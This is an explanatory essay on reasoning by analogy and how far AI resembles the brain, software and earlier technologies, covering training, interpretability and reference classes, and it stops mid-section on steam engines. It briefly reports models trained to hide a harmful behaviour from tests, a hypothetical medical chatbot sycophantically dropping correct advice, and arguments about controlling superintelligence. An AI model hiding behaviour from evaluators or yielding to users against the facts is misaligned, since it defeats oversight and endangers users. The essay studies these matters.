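# Why AI systems are hard to compare with anything else, and how far the brain can serve as a reference

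## How an analogy supports a conclusion, and what is being compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds programs able to do things people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, programming and proving theorems. The best-known AI programs today are large language models, which power products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People often use comparisons to work out how these systems will behave, how fast they will improve or how governments should handle them. They compare AI to ordinary software, aircraft, nuclear weapons, chimpanzees and dogs, biological evolution and, above all, the human brain.

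Researchers disagree about how useful it is to compare AI systems with other things. Some think that modern AI is a new kind of object, that no existing technology is similar enough to be a useful guide, and that scientists understand the brain, the closest candidate, too poorly for it to help. Others think that earlier technologies or the brain are good guides. To judge between these views, a reader needs to know roughly what an AI system is and when a similarity between two things supports a conclusion about one of them.

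### How engineers make a large language model

A large language model is a kind of artificial neural network: a program of many simple numerical units whose connection strengths come out of a training process, where a conventional program would have rules that somebody wrote. A single unit does very little. It takes in some numbers x, multiplies each by a weight w, adds the results together with a constant b, and puts the sum through a fixed function f:

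y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

One common choice of f turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. If f were linear, a chain of units would compute only a single weighted sum, so stacking them would gain nothing. Engineers arrange the units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The numbers w and b are the network's parameters, or weights. Large models have billions of them, and some have more than a trillion.

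Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the program turns each token into a list of numbers. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, in which layers of ordinary units alternate with "attention" layers that mix in information from earlier positions in the text. The network then outputs an estimated probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

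At first the weights are random and the estimates are worthless. Engineers then run a vast collection of web pages, books and computer code through the network and score each estimate with a quantity called the loss:

L = −ln(probability the network gave to the token that actually came next)

If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. Training aims to make the average loss as small as possible. Grammar, geography and arithmetic are not part of that objective, although a network that captures them will predict text better than one that doesn't.

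The method for reducing the loss is gradient descent. For every weight, calculus gives a slope, ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. An algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes in a single backward pass through the network. The program then moves each weight a small step downhill,

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step, and goes on to the next batch of text. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. At no point does anyone need to know what a particular weight is for.

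The result is good at continuing text but unreliable at answering questions, so companies train it further. They train it on examples of good answers, using the same loss. They also collect judgments about which of two answers is better, and adjust the weights to make the preferred kind more probable. Finally, they set it tasks that a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This last method is a form of reinforcement learning. The finished product often also includes ordinary software that lets the model search the web, run code and work through a task over many steps.

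The designers choose the layout of the network, the number of parameters, the training text, the loss, the tasks and how to score them. Training sets the weights, which determine the procedure the network uses to translate a sentence or add two numbers. Nobody writes that procedure down, so researchers in a field called interpretability try to recover it from the finished weights.

The claim "AI is like X" is ambiguous because it can refer to different aspects of AI. It can be about the units and their wiring, which is where comparisons with neurons start, or about the training process, which people liken to evolution or a child's upbringing. It can also be about the computations inside the finished network, its outward behaviour, or the technology's effects on the world once companies sell it. People who bring up nuclear weapons usually mean these effects. A likeness in one respect need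 not extend to another. For example, showing that artificial units resemble neurons doesn't show anything about how the trained system will act.

### The form of the argument

Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, sets out the standard form of an argument from analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013):

1. The source S and the target T share certain features P.
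2. S also has a further feature Q.
3. So T may have Q as well, or something like it.

In an analogy, the source is the familiar thing and the target is the less familiar one. The conclusion about the target may be true, but it does not follow with certainty. Philosophers use "positive analogy" for the features the two are known to share, "negative analogy" for those on which they are known to differ, and "neutral analogy" for features of the source that nobody has yet checked in the target. These terms go back to the economist and probability theorist John Maynard Keynes.

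Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, gave such arguments a useful layout in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966). She put the source in one column and the target in another. Here is an argument that the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid made in 1785 for life on other planets, with Mars as the target:

| Earth (source) | Mars (target) |
|---|---|
| orbits the sun | orbits the sun |
| has a moon | has moons |
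| turns on its axis | turns on its axis |
| is subject to gravity | is subject to gravity |
| supports life | may support life |

The rows of the table show the similarities, and each column shows how the features of one thing depend on each other, such as whether having a moon has anything to do with having life. This vertical link between the shared features and the feature to be inferred is the governing relation, and most of the philosophical work since Hesse has focused on it.

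### Why counting similarities fails

Bartha argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that counting shared properties cannot measure the strength of an analogy. John Stuart Mill had thought that if two well-studied things agree in nine out of ten known properties, the chance is 0.9 that they agree in any other. Bartha gives two reasons why this cannot work. First, properties do not come in natural units. "Orbits the sun" and "receives sunlight" could count as one likeness or two, and the ratio changes with that choice. Second, the list of properties is never a random sample, since an advocate of the analogy picks out the likenesses and a critic picks out the differences.

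Some similarities have no bearing on the conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein observed that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups, but this is not even slight evidence that congruent line segments do.

One might count shared relations instead of shared features, as the psychologist Dedre Gentner does. Her *Analogy* (2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. On her earlier structure-mapping theory, the more completely two systems of interlocking relations match, the better the inference. This improves on counting features, but Bartha gives a counterexample from the search for life on Mars. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is frozen today and was probably warmer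 3.5 billion years ago, so Antarctica matches present-day Mars more completely than it matches ancient Mars. But cold works against life, so this extra match weakens the argument, and ancient Mars is the more likely place for life.

Hesse's remedy was to require that the link within the source be causal, and that no essential part of it be known to fail in the target. She also wanted the similarities to be observable. Bartha thinks she was on the right track but too strict. Mathematicians often use analogies that involve no causal relations. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, noted that metal points attract the fluid, and proposed an experiment to see whether they attract lightning too. He knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and attraction to metal points, but the strong correlation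 between them was enough to justify the experiment.

Bartha's proposal in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) starts with the governing relation in the source, which may be causal, logical, functional or statistical. In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, Bartha (2020) reduces the proposal to a test. The test requires stating this relation and listing the critical factors, which are the features the relation relies on. At least one critical factor must have a known counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. If the analogy passes, its conclusion is worth investigating.

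For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so we might conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. In the proof for rectangles, the fixed perimeter means that the sides satisfy x + y = c, so the area is x(c − x). Its derivative, c − 2x, is zero when x = c/2, which makes the sides equal. The critical factors in this proof are a formula for the size, a fixed quantity that constrains the sides, and a calculus test for a maximum. Boxes have counterparts of all three, so the conjecture is a good one, and it is also true. Boxes differ greatly from rectangles in having depth, but this difference doesn't block any step of the reasoning.

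An analogy supports its conclusion most strongly when we know everything the inferred feature depends on. Suppose the price a buyer will pay for a used car depends only on its age, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. If two cars match in all six, it follows deductively that the buyer will pay the same price for either. Hardly any interesting comparison meets this condition.

### A drug and a planet

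In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds as treatments for spasms. Their chemical structure resembled morphine's. One of them, meperidine, made mice curve their tails into an S, an effect that only morphine had produced before. Schaumann thought the drug might also have morphine's narcotic effects, and tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and eventually people showed that it was an effective painkiller.

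The positive analogy here consists of only a chemical family resemblance and a bent tail. It was persuasive because the tail effect was peculiar to morphine, and so hinted at the particular way morphine acts on the body, which also produces its pain relief. Schaumann had no list of everything that determines a drug's effects, but he had a reason to think that these two effects went together. Adding that both drugs dissolve in water would have lengthened the list of similarities without strengthening the argument.

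Reid listed more likenesses, but their link to his conclusion was much weaker. Mercury also orbits the sun, turns on its axis and is subject to gravity, yet nobody expects to find anything living there. Reid claimed only that it was "not unreasonable to think" that other planets had inhabitants. The logician Susan Stebbing found the argument suggestive because its conclusion was so modest. Mill rejected it because so many possibly relevant facts about the planets were unknown. An argument can be good enough to make people curious without giving them grounds for belief, so the two verdicts are less opposed than they look.

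In a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Easwaran describes how the analogy guided later research on Mars. Life on Earth needs liquid water and an atmosphere, so the discovery that Mars lacked them counted heavily against Reid's argument, until evidence emerged that Mars had both several billion years ago. Low temperature looked like a fatal difference until biologists found organisms in Antarctic ice and rock. Reid listed having moons as a similarity, but the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides, and that difference could be critical if life on Earth began in tide pools, as some conjecture. Researchers had to study both planets to find out which rows of the table mattered.

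### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks it is a mistake to search for a general test of analogies. *Analogy* (Norton, 2011) collects analogies that met every formal requirement and still failed. For example, sound waves and water waves travel in a medium, and nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves must have one too, the ether. The likeness was real, and the link between wave and medium was causal for sound and water, but there is no ether. Norton points out that this analogy looked strong until physicists discovered further facts, so the textbook warning against weak analogies would not have helped.

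In Norton's view, an analogy supports its conclusion entirely through a fact about the two systems. His example is Galileo, who in 1610 saw points of light on the dark part of the moon, ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, and saw them grow and merge with it. Mountain peaks on Earth catch the sunrise in the same way, so Galileo concluded that the moon has mountains, and he calculated that the tallest was about four miles high. According to Norton, the inference rests on the fact that straight rays of sunlight cast the shadows in both places. Given that fact, the rest is geometry, and Galileo did not need Earth as his example. He could equally have used a person turning their head in a lamplit room, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), Norton extends the idea to all reasoning from evidence, arguing that each domain has its own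 logic, determined by the facts of that domain.

Engineers already test some analogies by measurement. The Reynolds analogy likens the way a fluid flowing through a pipe loses momentum to the way it loses heat. It is useful because momentum loss is easy to measure and heat loss is hard. Its exact form is the equation f/8 = St, where f is a measure of friction and St a measure of heat transfer. Engineers judge the analogy by measuring both sides of the equation, rather than by weighing similarities against differences. They have found that it fails for smooth flow, fails for liquids even in turbulent flow, and is a fairly poor approximation for gases in turbulent flow.

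Bartha accepts that no universal rule exists but objects that Norton's account fits only some cases. Often the common fact is what researchers are still trying to find. Before anyone could explain the sharp lines in the spectrum of hydrogen, some physicists supposed that atoms might vibrate like tuning forks, and looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The supposition was wrong but sensible to try, even though they had no independent evidence for it and therefore, on Norton's account, no warrant.

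This disagreement matters less once we consider how the conclusion will be used. Bartha's test is enough when the conclusion is only that something should be checked. If people are meant to expect a particular result and act on it, Norton's demand is the right one, and whoever offers the analogy should be able to name the fact that makes the source and the target behave alike.

### Four uses of an analogy

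People use analogies for at least four purposes, and each needs a different amount of support.

The least demanding use of an analogy is to explain an idea. Gentner and Smith (2012), in *Analogical Reasoning*, give the example of comparing an electric circuit to a plumbing system. The comparison works well because the equations have the same form. Voltage difference is current times resistance, and pressure difference is flow rate times a constant. But physicists know how circuits behave from studying circuits, so if the plumbing confuses a student, the teacher can drop it without anyone having to change a belief about electricity.

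An analogy can also show that something is possible. Birds are heavier than air and can fly, so heavier-than-air flight is physically possible. One example is enough to establish this, however much birds differ from aeroplanes. The example does not show that aeroplanes will flap their wings or that anyone will build one by a given date.

Suggesting a hypothesis requires more of an analogy, which has to single out one idea from the many that are merely possible. The chemist Joseph Priestley knew that gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, has no effect inside a hollow shell of uniform density. In 1769 he proposed that electric force follows the same inverse-square law, because a hollow charged sphere has no electrical influence inside it either. Bartha puts Schaumann's conjecture about meperidine in this class too. If such a hypothesis is wrong, the usual result is a wasted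 experiment. The harm can be greater, because an entrenched analogy can keep influencing which data people collect long after it has stopped being useful.

The most demanding use is to raise a probability, and here there is a technical obstacle. In the standard theory of rational belief, named after Thomas Bayes, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if it makes H more probable than it was on background knowledge K alone:

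Pr(H | E and K) > Pr(H | K)

The similarities in an analogy are usually already known. They are therefore part of the background knowledge K, so adding them as evidence doesn't change the probability of the hypothesis, and the analogy confirms nothing. One response is that an analogy helps to set the starting probability of a new hypothesis, before the evidence comes in. Another is to get new evidence from the source, as researchers do when they test a drug on animals, although they then need a reason to think that the animals and the patients respond alike.

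In many bad arguments from analogy, the writer uses the analogy to show that something is possible, or to make it vivid, and later treats it as likely.

### The reference class problem

Forecasters get probabilities from comparisons in a way that looks more objective. They count how often an outcome occurred in a set of past cases, called the reference class. If 30 of 1,000 similar ventures failed, they estimate a 3 per cent chance that the next one will fail.

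It is hard to decide which cases count as "similar", because every case belongs to many classes and the answer depends on which one is used. An insurer can class the same woman as a fifty-year-old, a smoker, a marathon runner or a resident of Leeds. John Venn described this difficulty in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later named it the reference class problem. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. But two narrow classes can overlap, as smokers and marathon runners do, with little or no data on people who are both. Narrowing the class also leaves fewer cases in it, until only the case in question remains, and that case has no past outcomes to draw on.

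Suppose someone wants to estimate the chance that a new AI system will cause a serious accident within ten years. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that one in a thousand software products has caused such an accident in that time, and one in ten new industrial technologies has. An AI system is a software product and arguably a new industrial technology, and the two estimates differ by a factor of a hundred. Counting more cases will not settle which estimate to use. Preferring one class means claiming that its members share with the AI system whatever causes or prevents accidents, which is a claim about the governing relation. Norton, replying to his critics, makes the same point about all reasoning from past cases to new ones. He argues that such reasoning succeeds only in an environment hospitable to it, and that whether the environment is hospitable is a matter of fact. If no past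 cases share the features that matter, a frequency is still easy to calculate from the available cases, but it is little use for estimating the AI system's risk.

### Questions to ask of any comparison

The philosophers' disagreements leave a fair amount of common ground, enough to yield four questions for any comparison between AI and something else.

1. What do the source and the target share, and in what respect? "The brain" and "the AI system" are each many things, and a likeness in wiring is not a likeness in behaviour.
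2. What links the shared features to the conclusion? Someone should be able to say why, in the source, the one goes with the other. Where nobody can, the comparison may still explain an idea or prompt an experiment.
3. What differs, and does the link depend on it? Most differences are harmless, as the depth of a box was. One is enough if it removes something the link relies on, and features that nobody has checked deserve the same suspicion.
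4. What direct evidence is there about the target itself? The curled tails of Schaumann's mice mattered while nobody had given meperidine to a patient. Once doctors had, the mice were beside the point. Reid could not visit Mars, but researchers can run an AI system thousands of times and record what it does, and where they have done so, the record should count for more than the resemblance.

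## The view that modern AI is a new kind of object

In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard University, argues that current AI systems are "fundamentally new objects". He accepts that the ingredients are old, since the idea of stacking layers of artificial neurons goes back to the late 1950s. But he claims that enough of an old ingredient can produce a different kind of thing, as often happens in science. He therefore distrusts articles that say AI is nothing new because it is just like X, or that it will certainly cause Y because it is just like X.

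He gives the word "computer" as one warning. From the 1700s it meant a person who did calculations for a living, and the machine was named after that job. Electronic computers eventually eliminated the job, although NASA still employed human computers into the 1960s. But this was a tiny part of their effect on working life. Somebody reasoning from the name in 1950 would have predicted the loss of that job but missed nearly all the other effects.

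### Parrots, JPEGs and new species

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch together sequences of words they have seen, according to probability and without reference to meaning. Barak grants that this is true of the training objective, which rewards a model for reproducing the statistics of its text. His reply is that success at this objective says little about what a model can do, and he supports it with figures from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. The version with 13 billion parameters had an average loss of 1.97, and the version with 175 billion had 1.73. Since the loss is −ln(probability of the right token), these correspond to probabilities of

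e^(−1.97) ≈ 0.14 and e^(−1.73) ≈ 0.177.

The larger model was only slightly better than the smaller one at imitating text, but it scored 94.2 per cent on three-digit subtraction, compared with 9.2 per cent for the smaller model.

Barak also points to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go. It first learned to predict human moves, then improved by playing against itself until it surpassed human players. Later versions needed no human games. The two examples refute the inference people usually draw from the parrot metaphor, that a system trained to imitate can never do more than imitate. They do not settle whether Bender and her co-authors were right to deny that language models grasp meaning.

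The writer Ted Chiang offered another comparison in the New Yorker in February 2023, calling ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail, and a model's parameters likewise take up far less space than the text it learned from. Chiang asked what use a blurry copy could be while the original was still available. Barak answers that ChatGPT already had 100 million users, so plenty of people had found a use for it. The number of users shows that people wanted something from ChatGPT other than a copy of the web, but it doesn't show that the compression claim is false.

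Barak has more sympathy for the idea that advanced AI will be like a new species. On a common version of this argument, human brains are three times the size of chimpanzee brains, so an AI with a "brain" three times the size of ours would be to us as we are to chimpanzees. He has no doubt that somebody will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature with its own goals, but he objects that the argument assumes all advanced AI will be like that, and he doubts that most powerful systems will be. Intelligence and agency evolved together in humans, but engineers may be able to build one without the other. He also objects that the comparison treats intelligence as a single quantity. Chess players can be ranked by rating, but even pure mathematicians can't be ranked this way, because each of the best can prove theorems that the others cannot.

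He treats one of his own metaphors the same way. He thinks human learning is a better model for deep learning than classical statistics is. If so, networks, like schoolchildren, should benefit greatly from a curriculum that runs from easy material to hard. In 2023 he had yet to see a convincing demonstration of this, so he gave up that inference while keeping the metaphor.

Barak's rule follows from these cases. He suggests we can say at most that a particular aspect of AI is like X, or that certain types of AI system, used in a certain way, are like X. This allows many comparisons, as long as we specify the aspect or use. In *Blinded by Analogies*, an essay about the first chatbots, Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, described how broader comparisons misled users. New users thought of the chatbots as robots or search engines, so they asked for facts, which those models often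 got wrong, and overlooked the generation of ideas, which the models did well. Those models are long out of date, but people can make the same mistake with any new system.

### Grown more than built

Barak mostly argues that each familiar object matches AI only in part. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, identifies a specific feature that he considers new. He writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI developers do not understand how their own creations work, and that this is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

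Amodei contrasts these systems with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote code for tipping. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody knows at a precise level why it used one word rather than another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake in a task it usually gets right. Amodei borrows a saying from his co-founder Chris Olah, that these systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener picks the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, but does not decide where each branch goes. Similarly, AI developers set up the training, and the model's internal mechanisms emerge from it.

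The comparison with a plant supports the inference that people have to study a neural network to find out how it works, because in both cases they set the conditions for growth but not the structure that results. Interpretability researchers do this kind of study. Emmanuel Ameisen, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, explains in O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World* that his team looks for parts of a model that become active in different contexts and then switches them off to see what changes. He says few people would analyse a program that way, but it is how they would try to understand a mouse. The comparison with a plant does not support the idea that a model will spread by itself or resist being cut down, because growing without a designed structure does not produce those features.

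AI systems also differ from living things in a way that helps researchers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a summary of research at Anthropic, points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input, which biologists cannot do with a mouse. In Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*, Thomas Fel, who studies AI vision models, therefore prefers the term "glass box" to the usual "black box", because everything inside is visible even though nobody knows yet what it means.

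### How much researchers can explain

The main obstacle is that single neurons are hard to interpret. In early vision models, researchers found neurons that responded to wheels or to cars, and could even show that the car neuron used the wheels underneath to detect cars. But in language models, Amodei recalls, most neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using a pattern across many neurons for each concept.

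Researchers try to separate these patterns with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. Let x be the list of neuron activations at some point in the model. The autoencoder turns x into a much longer list f, then tries to rebuild x from it:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts W, V, b and c to make this quantity small:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term preserves the information in x. The second pushes most entries of f to zero, and λ sets its strength. A few active entries, called features, then describe each input, and many features correspond to something a person can name. Amodei's examples include "genres of music that express discontent". When Anthropic's researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

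By 2025 researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If the total were a billion, 30 million would be 3 per cent.

Anthropic's researchers had also begun to trace how features affect one another, in chains called circuits. The best-known circuit handles the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". This is evidence that the model takes an intermediate step. The researchers found the circuit by building a more interpretable surrogate, meant to mirror the model's processing, and grouping its features into clusters that each stand for a concept such as Texas (*Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, 2026). But two networks can produce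 the same output by different internal procedures, so a surrogate may contain circuits that the original lacks. Barez, Wu and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and that he expected there to be millions. The company aimed to use interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027, and Amodei strongly expected a dependable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

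In late 2026 the explanations are still partial. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. It describes a large gap between explaining one behaviour in GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, and explaining planning or deception in a leading system. Barez and colleagues report that training one type of surrogate for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of hours of processor time, and they judge the same task intractable for the largest models. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a Stanford University website, mentions the AxBench benchmark, on which sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple methods.

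Explanations that look complete can also turn out not to be. Barez and colleagues describe small networks trained on group operations, a topic in algebra. In 2023 one team proposed an account of the procedure the networks had learned. In 2024 another team called that account incomplete and offered a different one. In 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete and proposed a framework that covered both. If specialists needed three attempts to explain these small networks, a neat explanation of a commercial model deserves some caution. The field has also had successes. After researchers trained models to hide a harmful behaviour from standard tests, others detected it from the models' internal activations.

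In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had misread the evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an old vision model famously responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Cammarata concluded that it detects pointed shapes, because it also responds to foxes and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In 2023 he had managed to interpret 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) gives a figure near 90 per cent from his preliminary audit of a larger open model, Qwen3-32B. In that audit he counted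 the two directions of each neuron's response separately.

A sample of 500 is large enough to make the 70 per cent figure precise to within a few points, but what should count as one meaning is in doubt. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and says the result is "not a significant update to the big picture". He adds that knowing each neuron's main function would not guarantee a complete understanding, since a neuron for pointed objects might do something different in combination with a neuron for socks. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper.

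This dispute bears on Amodei's version of the novelty claim. "We do not understand it" partly describes our own knowledge, so better tools could make it false even if AI didn't change. If Cammarata is right, AI would still be unusual in being grown, but it would be much less mysterious.

### Six properties and their nearest precedents

We can test the claim that modern AI is a new kind of object by listing AI's properties and, for each one, looking for the nearest familiar thing that shares it.

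| Property of modern AI | Nearest existing thing | Where that thing differs from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody designed the mechanism | Bred animals, such as sheepdogs | Nobody can copy a dog exactly or record its whole brain |
| General use | Computers; markets, which can price almost anything | Engineers designed the computer; nobody can copy a market |
| Exact copying | Ordinary software | Programmers wrote its instructions |
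| Full internal access without full understanding | Drugs whose molecular structure chemists knew before anyone knew how they worked | The unexplained part is in the patient's body, which nobody can read out in full |
| Uneven skills | Chess programs; tracker dogs | Each is good at one narrow kind of task |
| Action in pursuit of goals | Animals; companies | Nobody can make a million identical ones overnight |

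Every row has a precedent, so no single property makes AI new. Some precedents are very close. For example, a trained model is a set of files full of numbers, as *No One Knows How AI Works* explains, and anyone who has the files can copy them as exactly as any other software.

Every tool is better at some things than others, but the pattern is unusual in AI. People's abilities tend to go together, so an employer can infer from a medical degree that the holder will also manage the simpler parts of the job. Barak noted in 2023 that ChatGPT produced impressive feats alongside stupid mistakes. Those particular mistakes are in the past, but the same kind of inference can still fail for AI. Barez and colleagues illustrate this with an invented medical chatbot. A user who has fainted asks what to do, and the chatbot correctly advises a visit to hospital. The user says it is probably just stress,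 and the chatbot agrees and drops its advice. A doctor who knew enough to give the first answer would be unlikely to give the second. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user sycophancy, and were still working on methods to reduce it in 2026.

No earlier object seems to have had all six properties. This alone proves little, since any object is unique if the list of its properties is long enough. The combination matters only if the familiar ways of handling one property depend on another being absent.

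The best argument for treating modern AI as a new kind of object is that it combines properties that are easier to manage separately. Regulators can test a drug whose mechanism nobody understands because it has a few stated uses, and a trial can check each of them. A general-purpose model has no such list. Handlers can rely on a guide dog without understanding its brain because someone has tested that particular dog, and if it has a dangerous quirk, other dogs probably don't share it. An AI model's quirks are present in every copy. Faults in ordinary software are also copied, but an engineer can usually trace a fault to the instruction that caused it and correct that instruction, because a person wrote the program. A model's behavior is instead learned in training. Each precedent is still useful for the property it shares with AI, but there is reason to expect trouble when someone applies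 the whole precedent.

The combination also has advantages that its precedents lack. Researchers can run the same experiment on identical copies of a model, change one thing inside it, and then undo the change. Drug researchers and dog trainers have no method as good. *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, similarly argues that most natural sciences must first struggle to get information, whereas AI researchers already have all of it and need to work out what it means.

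### Systems that people understand only in principle

Amodei weakens his own claim in a footnote that lists other systems people understand in general but not in detail, including snowflakes, economies, the evolution of humans, the developing brain and cellular automata. Cellular automata, which predate ChatGPT by decades, are an especially awkward case for his claim. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state according to simple fixed rules. Its inventor knows all the rules and can inspect every cell, but still may not fully understand how it behaves, because running the program may be the only way to find out what pattern it will produce.

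Technology has precedents as well. Engineers used steam engines, and doctors used many drugs, before anyone could explain how they worked. "Essentially unprecedented" is therefore too strong if it means only that people don't understand how AI works.

Modern AI is still new in a narrower sense, because companies manufacture a general-purpose product to do intellectual work and cannot explain its particular decisions. Companies do not make and sell economies or snowflakes, and people do not use cellular automata for work such as reviewing contracts. The systems in the footnote may also offer some guidance, because people who understand a system only in principle can still forecast some of its regularities. An economist who cannot predict tomorrow's price of wheat can expect a shortage if the government caps the price far below what farmers will accept. Between the two sizes of GPT-3 that Barak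 compared, loss fell only modestly while performance on subtraction changed drastically, so anyone forecasting AI has to know which quantities behave regularly, which they can learn by measuring AI systems but not by studying snowflakes.

### When "AI is different" answers everything

A more serious worry is that novelty can become an excuse. *But AI is Different*, a guest essay on a Substack newsletter, argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe use the phrase to dismiss any precedent that points the other way. It gives three cases:

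1. Societies have kept coerced populations under control for thousands of years, so people could control AI. The usual reply is that slaves had limited power and broadly human goals, while a superintelligence would have neither.
2. Humans and chimpanzees do not single-mindedly maximise anything, so there is no reason to expect it of AI. The reply is that a sufficiently intelligent system will find something to maximise.
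3. The pace of building computing hardware limits how fast AI can improve itself. The reply is that a more capable system will get around limits that seem binding to us.

The essay identifies three moves behind these replies. The first treats the system as unlike any past case, the second assumes that enough intelligence can overcome any obstacle, and the third describes the future system so vaguely that it can differ in whatever way the argument requires. No observation could count against a belief defended this way, which the essay argues is why people with the same facts put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50 per cent. It adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system from reasoning alone should be less reliable still.

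In a reply posted below the essay, an account that describes itself as an autonomous AI agent argues that if the evidence is too thin to take AI out of a reference class, it is also too thin to put AI in one, so the reasonable response is wide uncertainty. This is right about anyone who treats a precedent as the default and makes everyone else justify departing from it. The account also argues that uncertainty favours caution, but that needs a further premise about how the possible losses compare.

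The three cases are weak to different degrees. In the first, the claimed difference is relevant to why the precedent worked. Coercion depends on the coercer being stronger and on the victim fearing pain or death, so it would not work on a system that was stronger than the coercer and had no such fears. Whether a given AI is like that is a factual question. In the third case, the reply relies on something clever turning up, without identifying a way around the shortage of hardware. The same reply would work equally well against any limit.

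A claimed difference should therefore meet the same standard as a claimed likeness. Anyone who proposes one should say which link in the precedent it breaks and what observation would show that AI lacks that link. The properties in the table can meet this standard because they describe systems that exist, while claims about an unspecified future superintelligence often can't.

Applied this way, the standard gives different answers to different questions about the same technology. Another reader of the essay accepts past technologies as a fairly good guide to how quickly AI will spread through the economy, but does not accept that AI won't automate all intellectual work just because electricity, television and the internet didn't. AI has a clear mechanism for doing such work by itself, which those technologies lacked.

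## The view that earlier technologies and institutions are good guides

Researchers who think history can guide us about AI use different precedents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, points to machines that engineers built before anyone had a theory of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, point to the slow spread of electricity. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, whose fields run from political science to statistics, compare large models to print, markets and bureaucracies. These comparisons support different conclusions, so a reader can accept one and reject another.

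### Machines that worked before anyone could explain them

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi used an award speech at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to complain that the field had become alchemy. He said engineers had collected tricks that made neural networks train well, but often could not explain why a trick worked or why a network suddenly failed. He granted that alchemists had advanced metallurgy and glass-making. But they had also believed they could turn lead into gold, and he wanted something better for systems that people would rely on in health care.

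LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that useful devices have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, and the computer before computer science. He compared criticising engineers for lacking a theory to criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot, the physicist who later analysed the limits of steam engines. Theorists prefer simple phenomena, he wrote, and take up a complicated one only when it has practical importance. He also thought attitudes like Rahimi's had already done harm. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge.

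Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of a coal mine. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Newcomen had no theory of heat, although Denis Papin and others had already experimented with steam and air pressure. His engine wasted most of its coal because the jet cooled the cylinder along with the steam, and the next charge of steam had to reheat the cylinder.

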